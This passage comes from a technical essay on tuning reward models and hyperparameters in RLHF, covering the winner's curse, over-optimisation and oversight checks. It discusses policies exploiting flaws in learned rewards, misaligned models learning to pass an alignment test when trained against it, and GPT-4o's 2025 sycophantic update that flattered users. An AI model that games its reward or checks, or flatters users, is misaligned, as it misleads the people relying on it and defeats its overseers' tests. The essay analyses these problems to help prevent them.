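In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models with comparable scores on three benchmarks produced very different policies. The learned reward rose steadily under both, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the other collapsed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims that its scores correlate with policy quality much more strongly than those of other benchmarks, so a better choice of test questions may help.

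Accuracy is therefore suitable for rejecting poor reward models but not for choosing among good ones. With 1,000 held-out comparisons and 70% accuracy, the standard error is 1.4 points, so small gaps between models may also be due to chance. A team can keep the few most accurate models, check that each gives different scores to the policy's own answers to the same prompt, and do a short training run with each. It can then choose among the models using true judgements of the resulting answers.

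The reward model's held-out accuracy can't help tune the penalty strength, caps or shaping terms. These settings change the policy but not the reward model, so the accuracy is the same for every configuration in the sweep.

### Model judges and human raters

A model judge makes it affordable to compare many more answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) combined a cheap judge with labels that cost 16 times as much. The method learns from a small labelled sample how the judge's scores relate to the expensive labels, then uses that relationship to correct all the scores. With 5% of the expensive labels, it ranked pairs of policies correctly 99% of the time, at one fourteenth of the cost of labelling every answer. A saving this large seems to depend on reusing one policy's labels for the others, because labelling 5% of every policy's answers would cost 1 + 0.05 × 16 =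 1.8 times as much as a judge score per answer, about a ninth of the full 16.

Confidence intervals calculated from the raw judge scores never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan also use a small labelled sample from each new policy to test whether the correction still holds. One deliberately adversarial policy failed this test, so the method gave no estimate of its quality.

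A simple version of the correction adds the average difference between human and judge ratings to the judge's overall average. Suppose human and judge ratings each have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.3. Then 200 human ratings combined with judge ratings on 2,000 other answers are about as precise as 430 human ratings alone. If the judge's ratings were unrelated to the human ones, the differences would have a standard deviation of 0.71, and the combined estimate would be less precise than one from the human ratings alone.

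Besides the length and position biases described earlier, judges may favour text from their own model family. Using a judge from a different family reduces this bias.

A judge that resembles the reward model is a more serious problem. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics do the same task and share weaknesses, including reliance on accidental patterns. Suppose training raises the learned reward by 1 point, half from real improvement and half from exploited errors. A judge whose errors are unrelated to the reward model's would report an improvement of 0.5 on average. If the judge's errors were as large as the reward model's and had a correlation of 0.8 with them, it would report about 0.9. Using the same judge over many rounds of tuning adds another risk, because the tuning choices start to fit the judge's errors.

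People are slower and more expensive, but their mistakes are less likely to match those of the reward model. This advantage shrinks if the raters also supplied the preference data.

### When human ratings are wrong

Human ratings measure the true reward with some error. Part of this error is random, and more comparisons can average it out. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a true win rate of 55% appears as 54.5%, and detecting it takes about 970 comparisons instead of 780.

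Mistakes that raters share are worse than independent ones. Raters may prefer a confident answer because they can't check its facts, or an agreeable one because it supports their opinion. If a worse policy wins 58% of comparisons for such a reason, collecting 5,000 comparisons only makes the team more certain of the wrong choice. The preference data behind the learned reward may contain the same mistake, in which case training has already pushed the policy towards the answers that raters wrongly prefer.

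Blind rating removes some of the bias. Raters should see the answers in random order, without knowing which configuration produced each one or what learned reward it received. This prevents the team's hopes from influencing the ratings, but it doesn't correct a preference for confident prose, because raters can still see how an answer is written.

Written criteria can help with that. Raters might have to list factual errors, then check whether the answer meets each part of the request, before giving an overall preference. The team should decide how to weigh these before seeing any results, so that it can't choose weights that favour its preferred configuration. But anything the criteria leave out, such as whether a medical answer omits an important warning, may count for less than it would in a free judgement.

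A team can check its raters by including answers with deliberate errors. If the raters catch 30 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. If the rate is low, the remaining budget may be better spent on experts, or on giving raters time and tools to look up claims and run code. The check only covers kinds of error that someone on the team already knows how to recognise.

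## How tuning becomes optimisation against the wrong objective

Every selection score contains some error, even one based on careful human ratings. A team that trains many configurations and keeps the highest-scoring one therefore selects for errors that inflate the score as well as for good policies. Training searches for a high learned reward in much the same way, but by following a gradient rather than choosing from a list of configurations.

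### The winner's curse

Suppose a team compares 25 configurations whose true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The selection score is true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, also with a standard deviation of 1, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 25 normal draws lies on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is about 1.97 × 1.41 = 2.8 above the mean. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of this lead on average, and the winner's true quality is only about 1.4 above the mean. This is the winner's curse, named after auctions in which the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the prize.

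The winner is still 1.4 better than a configuration picked at random, though selecting by true quality would have gained 1.97. In this model, a larger sweep always helps a little more. With 100 configurations, the winner's score averages 3.5 and its true quality averages 1.8.

Gao and colleagues give the general rule for normally distributed quality and error. The share of the winner's lead that is real equals

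variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

The share of a measured lead that is real shrinks as the candidates become more alike. If the finalists' true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.5 and the measurement error still has a standard deviation of 1, 20% of any lead is real. Choosing between fine adjustments at the end of a project therefore mostly selects for measurement error, unless the measurement also becomes more precise.

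Under this rule, a higher score always means higher expected quality. But Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall as the learned reward rose, so they concluded that something besides independent, well-behaved noise was present.

### When one configuration exploits the score

If one of the 25 is replaced with a configuration whose true quality is 3 below average, but whose outputs earn a 6 by exploiting a flaw in the selection score, there is about a 0.03% chance that any of the other 24 will score higher. The team therefore chooses the exploiting configuration almost every time and ends up 3 below average. Picking at random would have left it an expected 0.12 below. Scoring the same policies on more prompts doesn't help, because the flaw is systematic.

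A real team doesn't know whether its sweep contains such a configuration. Suppose 4% of the configurations in its range exploit the score in this way, and the team draws from the range at random.

| Configurations tried | Chance that at least one exploits the score | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.2 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 12% | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 34% | 3.5 | −0.28 |
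| 25 | 64% | 4.8 | −1.42 |
| 100 | 98% | 6.0 | −2.92 |

The score rises with every row, while the true quality rises slightly and then collapses. The same pattern appears in over-optimisation during training, where the number of training steps increases instead of the size of the sweep.

A large gap between the best and second-best configurations can be a sign that the winner is exploiting a flaw in the learned reward. Among 25 ordinary configurations, the winner beats the runner-up by 0.6 on average, while a single configuration that exploits a flaw wins by about 3.2. When the gap is unusually large, a team should therefore read the winner's outputs before trusting it. If several configurations exploit the same flaw, though, they will score about equally well and none will stand out.

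### Measuring the pressure from selection

Best-of-n sampling, described earlier for choosing between answers, also describes a sweep that draws n configurations at random and keeps the best. If u is the percentile of a configuration's score within the range, the winner's percentile has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence between the winner's distribution and a random draw is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) for the winner. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is

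ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For 25 configurations this gives 3.22 − 0.96, or about 2.3 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. The true divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the same outcome is unlikely to come up twice among the n draws, as with settings drawn from a continuous range. They also show that the best of the n draws beats a fresh random draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 96% for n = 25.

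The risk is limited because the density nuⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n. A sweep of 25 is therefore at most 25 times as likely as a random draw to select any given kind of configuration. If only one configuration in 1,000 gets a misleadingly high selection score, the team will choose one at most 2.5% of the time.

But the 2.3 nats measure only the distance between a random configuration and the chosen one, not how far each configuration's policy has already moved from the reference policy. In the invented summarisation sweep earlier, the policy trained with no penalty was 190 nats from the reference, and picking it from five settings adds at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats. Choosing among 25 answers from the reference policy is far safer, because an answer with a one-in-a-million probability still has less than a 25-in-a-million chance of being chosen. Hard training can make that answer a policy's usual response,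 and a single careless choice of configuration can then select that policy.

Gao and colleagues similarly say that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the last one ended. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in their runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They add that a small, well-aimed change to a policy could greatly alter its behaviour while barely increasing KL divergence, so a low KL divergence doesn't prove that the policy is safe.

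A sweep can also undo the restraint a setting was meant to provide. For example, choosing the penalty strength β by the learned reward selects the weakest penalty, as shown earlier. A different selection score that shares some of the learned reward's errors also biases the choice towards weaker penalties, but less strongly.

Repeated sweeps add optimisation pressure faster than one large sweep. Drawing 75 configurations at random and keeping the best gives 3.3 nats. Three rounds of 25, with each later round centred on the previous winner, could in principle single out one possibility in 15,625 (25³), or 9.7 nats. Automatic tuning programs work this way, as do people who use earlier results to plan their next runs.

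### Does selecting on a check spoil it?

Training a policy to pass a check usually makes the check less informative. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating Against a Misalignment Detector Is Very Different to Training Against One*, argues that using a check only to select among trained policies is much safer. If selection made the check just as uninformative, holding measurements back from training would achieve little.

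In his example, 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its designers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, and a tiny change to a model's parameters can turn a fail into a pass. If the developer penalises failure during training, misaligned models probably learn to pass, so a model that passes has about a 10% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead leaves the test out of training, discards every model that fails and tries another idea, the chance is 50%, because 9% of ideas produce an aligned model that passes and 9% produce a misaligned one that does.

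MacDermott compares this to finding a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. The method works if they don't know about it in advance, but fails if a poster offers a million pounds for the translation, since anyone can then look it up.

The calculation is correct, but it depends on accepting the first model that passes. MacDermott acknowledges that people usually look for the highest score and use earlier results to choose what to try next. In the example with 4% exploiting configurations, a team that accepts the first configuration scoring above 1 needs 3.7 runs on average. The accepted configuration has a 15% chance of being an exploiting one, however long the search takes. Its average true quality is 0.34, which is better than keeping the maximum from a sweep of any size. A threshold of 2 is too high because it raises that chance to 35% and lowers the average quality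 to −0.18.

The 50% also depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently. A commenter on MacDermott's post expected their outcomes to be strongly correlated, with many ideas working if the problem is easy and almost none if it is hard. *When Is It Better to Train on the Alignment Proxy?*, a longer reply, makes the same objection and notes that successive runs often differ only in a few hyperparameters. Runs in a sweep typically share a reward model too, so if it is badly flawed, every configuration may be bad.

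Suppose there is an 80% chance that no configuration is good and a 20% chance that half of them are, so each configuration still has a 10% chance of being good. If the first one tested passes MacDermott's test, its chance of being good rises to 50%. If the first five fail and the sixth passes, the sixth has only a 6% chance, because the failures make it more likely that none of them is good. Interpreting a pass therefore requires knowing how many configurations were tried.

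The reply's main argument is that training on a check can be worth the damage to it. Bayes' rule gives

odds of aligned after a pass = odds before × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned).

With MacDermott's figures, the odds that a model which passes the test is aligned are 1/9 × 9 = 1, a probability of 50%. If training on the test made every model pass, the test would no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones, but the developer would still be better off if the training also raised the share of aligned models to 60%. Training on the test also takes fewer runs. Selection needs 5.6 runs on average in MacDermott's example, and if each run cost $10 billion, as in the reply's example, a developer who could afford only one would have nothing to select from.

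The arithmetic is right here too, but the developer can't tell whether the share of aligned models has reached 60% or stayed at 10%, since every model passes in both cases. Telling them apart requires a second check that played no part in training. The developer can avoid this problem with the reply's preferred approach, which is to apply a good check to cheap throwaway runs and learn which training ideas to abandon.

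Leaving a check out of training doesn't guarantee that it's independent either. Another commenter pointed out that the check may already be correlated with the training objective. A second reward model built on the same annotators' preferences is an obvious case.

MacDermott's claim seems right for a single, modest sweep of n configurations, where selection can make a deceptive configuration at most n times more likely, while gradient descent has no such limit. It is weaker for long adaptive searches and for checks that share errors with the learned reward.

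### Reward settings that suit only one training setup

Keeping the sweep small is one way to limit selection pressure, but this is harder to do because reward settings and ordinary hyperparameters depend on each other.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied this with a simple game. An agent on a small grid has 200 steps to find food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again at random. The true reward is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A designer assigns a reward to each of the four possible states (hungry or not, thirsty or not), and the agent trains on those rewards.

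The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the true reward the agents earned during training. They then changed one hyperparameter and ranked the functions again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Change in the learning algorithm | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
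| discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| discount factor from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

A tau of 0.07 means two reward functions kept their order only about 54% of the time. Booth and colleagues also compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions that people had written. Of the six pairwise correlations between algorithms, the highest was 0.25 and the rest lay between −0.08 and 0.13. Random variation between runs lowers these figures somewhat but can't explain the largest differences, which persisted after up to 1,000 further training runs per setting.

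The retests also show the winner's curse, because they confirmed a difference that the original result had exaggerated. One reward function stood out because agents trained with the DDQN algorithm earned 232,055 with it over ten runs, while agents trained with another algorithm, A2C, earned 107. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, judging by the midpoints of the reported intervals.

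Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its hyperparameters for the same game. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that a reward function they had discarded clearly beat the one they submitted under at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is fairly loose because losing under one algorithm is enough to count as overfitting, and the test ignored the settings each participant had used.

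More worryingly, 16 of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong when food and water were far apart. Most participants had rated how good each state was and forgotten that rewards add up over time. One gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy under that function was to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. The participants could see the true reward plotted on their screens as they worked. A team with a learned reward has no such plot, although one small game is limited evidence of how often the team would make similar mistakes.

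Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a hyperparameter to help the agent learn. In a project with a learned reward, the selection score has to be the definition that states the problem. Changing the discount factor or algorithm is then a reason to retune the shaping terms, while the selection score stays fixed.

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, mapped in more detail how the best reward weights depend on the hyperparameters, using a simulated moon landing. They paired three hyperparameters with three reward weights and tried 100 values of each, with ten runs per combination. The best weight on distance to the landing pad changed a lot with the hyperparameters, the one on speed changed less, and the one on tilting hardly changed. So some reward settings can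 be tuned separately, but it is hard to know in advance which ones.

A program then tuned both kinds of setting in four environments. On Humanoid, where the true objective is the distance walked, tuning both gave the best results with each of two algorithms.

| What the program tuned | PPO | Soft Actor-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4,196 | 3,273 |
| reward weights | 4,464 | 5,284 |
| hyperparameters | 4,826 | 4,881 |
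| both | 5,433 | 6,033 |

In easier environments, tuning both usually did about as well as tuning one. Dierkes and colleagues retrained every winning configuration with ten new random seeds before reporting it, which makes the results depend much less on luck.

They recommend joint tuning as standard practice, which seems reasonable when the objective is known. The program compared configurations on distance walked, which the reward weights can't change directly. If it had compared them on the shaped reward, it could have raised the score by increasing the weights without improving the walk. When the selection score is imperfect, joint tuning also means comparing more candidates on that score. Two settings with five values each make 25 configurations, and a third makes 125. A team can instead fix the settings it can derive, then sample a few dozen joint configurations of the rest at random,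 though it may miss the best one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best-known case of a flawed model passing its maker's checks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

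The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

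Changes to the reward can each pass a test alone and still fail when combined. Suppose the primary signal lowers the reward of a flattering answer by 0.5, and each of three new signals raises it by 0.2. With any one of the new signals, flattery still lowers the reward by 0.3, but with all three it raises the reward by 0.1, so training starts to encourage it.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of other users. Both gave good results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI approved the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

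Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, add details from interviews with current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, but the company released it.

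This is partly a tuning case. The weights on the reward signals are settings, like a shaping strength, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chose among many candidates by their scores. The A/B test used as a check also shared a bias with the thumbs ratings used in training. Both measure whether users are pleased in the moment, so a model that had learned to please them would do well on both.

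Training on the ratings probably caused more of the damage than selecting among candidates did. OpenAI has not said how many candidates it compared or how their scores differed, so outsiders can't separate the two effects. The case also differs from one in which no one can observe the true reward, because OpenAI had the tone team's judgement before the release, and that judgement was close to the true reward.

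*A/B Testing Could Lead LLMs to Retain Users Instead of Helping Them* argues that releasing only the updates that do well in A/B tests is a form of optimisation, probably for keeping users. The essay describes the optimisation pressure as low, at one bit of information per proposed update. Ten such decisions could still single out one sequence of updates in 1,024. The one-bit figure also excludes the effect of training on each update before the test.

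### Safeguards and what they cost

A team can write down its range of settings, number of seeds, selection score and rule for choosing before the first run. If it doesn't, it will be choosing among far more candidates than it thinks. With 25 configurations, 20 saved checkpoints of each and four possible scores, there are 2,000 ways to choose a winner, and the best-of-n formula gives up to 6.6 nats of optimisation pressure. Many of those candidates are nearly identical, so the real pressure is lower, but still more than the team planned for. The drawback of a fixed plan is that the best setting may lie outside its range. The team can then run a second sweep, as long as it counts the candidates from both.

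The count of runs should include every run that someone could have chosen, such as restarts with a new seed and a colleague's abandoned attempts, so that the team can judge how surprising the winner's score is. The team can also score each policy again on new prompts to estimate the random error, then use that estimate to discount the winner's lead. In the example with equal variances, the discount would halve the lead. This method takes extra evaluations and makes the result look less impressive, and it can't correct an error that recurs on every prompt.

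The team should keep one check unused until the end. In the mild example, a new score with independent errors would average 1.4 for the winner, and the fall from 2.8 would reveal the winner's curse. In the severe example, a check without the same flaw would expose the exploiting configuration immediately. Reserving data for this check makes the sweep less precise. Setting aside 400 of 1,000 human comparisons increases the sweep's standard errors by 29%. The check is also fully independent only once, because if the winner fails and the team goes back to choose another, the check becomes part of the selection. The team should therefore decide beforehand what to do after a failure, such as keeping the current model, and let a failure stop the release. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good.

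When two settings score almost equally, the more conservative one, with the stronger penalty or the shorter run, is usually the better choice. Scores can reasonably be treated as almost equal if the gap between them is smaller than its standard error. With equal variances, giving up a lead of 0.4 in the score loses only 0.2 of true quality on average. Dierkes and colleagues tested another cautious rule, which subtracts the standard deviation of a policy's performance across episodes from its average. On Humanoid with Soft Actor-Critic, this reduced the variation from 12% of the average to 1% without lowering the average. However, the rule favours consistency, so it does not penalise a policy that consistently exploits a flawed score.

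Returning to an older model isn't necessarily cautious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored in April had also been too sycophantic, going by how the company's chief executive described the last couple of updates.

Finally, a team should publish how it chose its settings: the ranges it searched, the number of runs, the selection score, the results of the losing configurations, and whether anyone looked at a gold reward or true judgements during tuning. This account takes a page or two and may reveal things a company would prefer to keep private. Ono and colleagues said which of their penalty strengths they had tuned on the gold reward, so readers can discount those results and treat the untuned ones differently.
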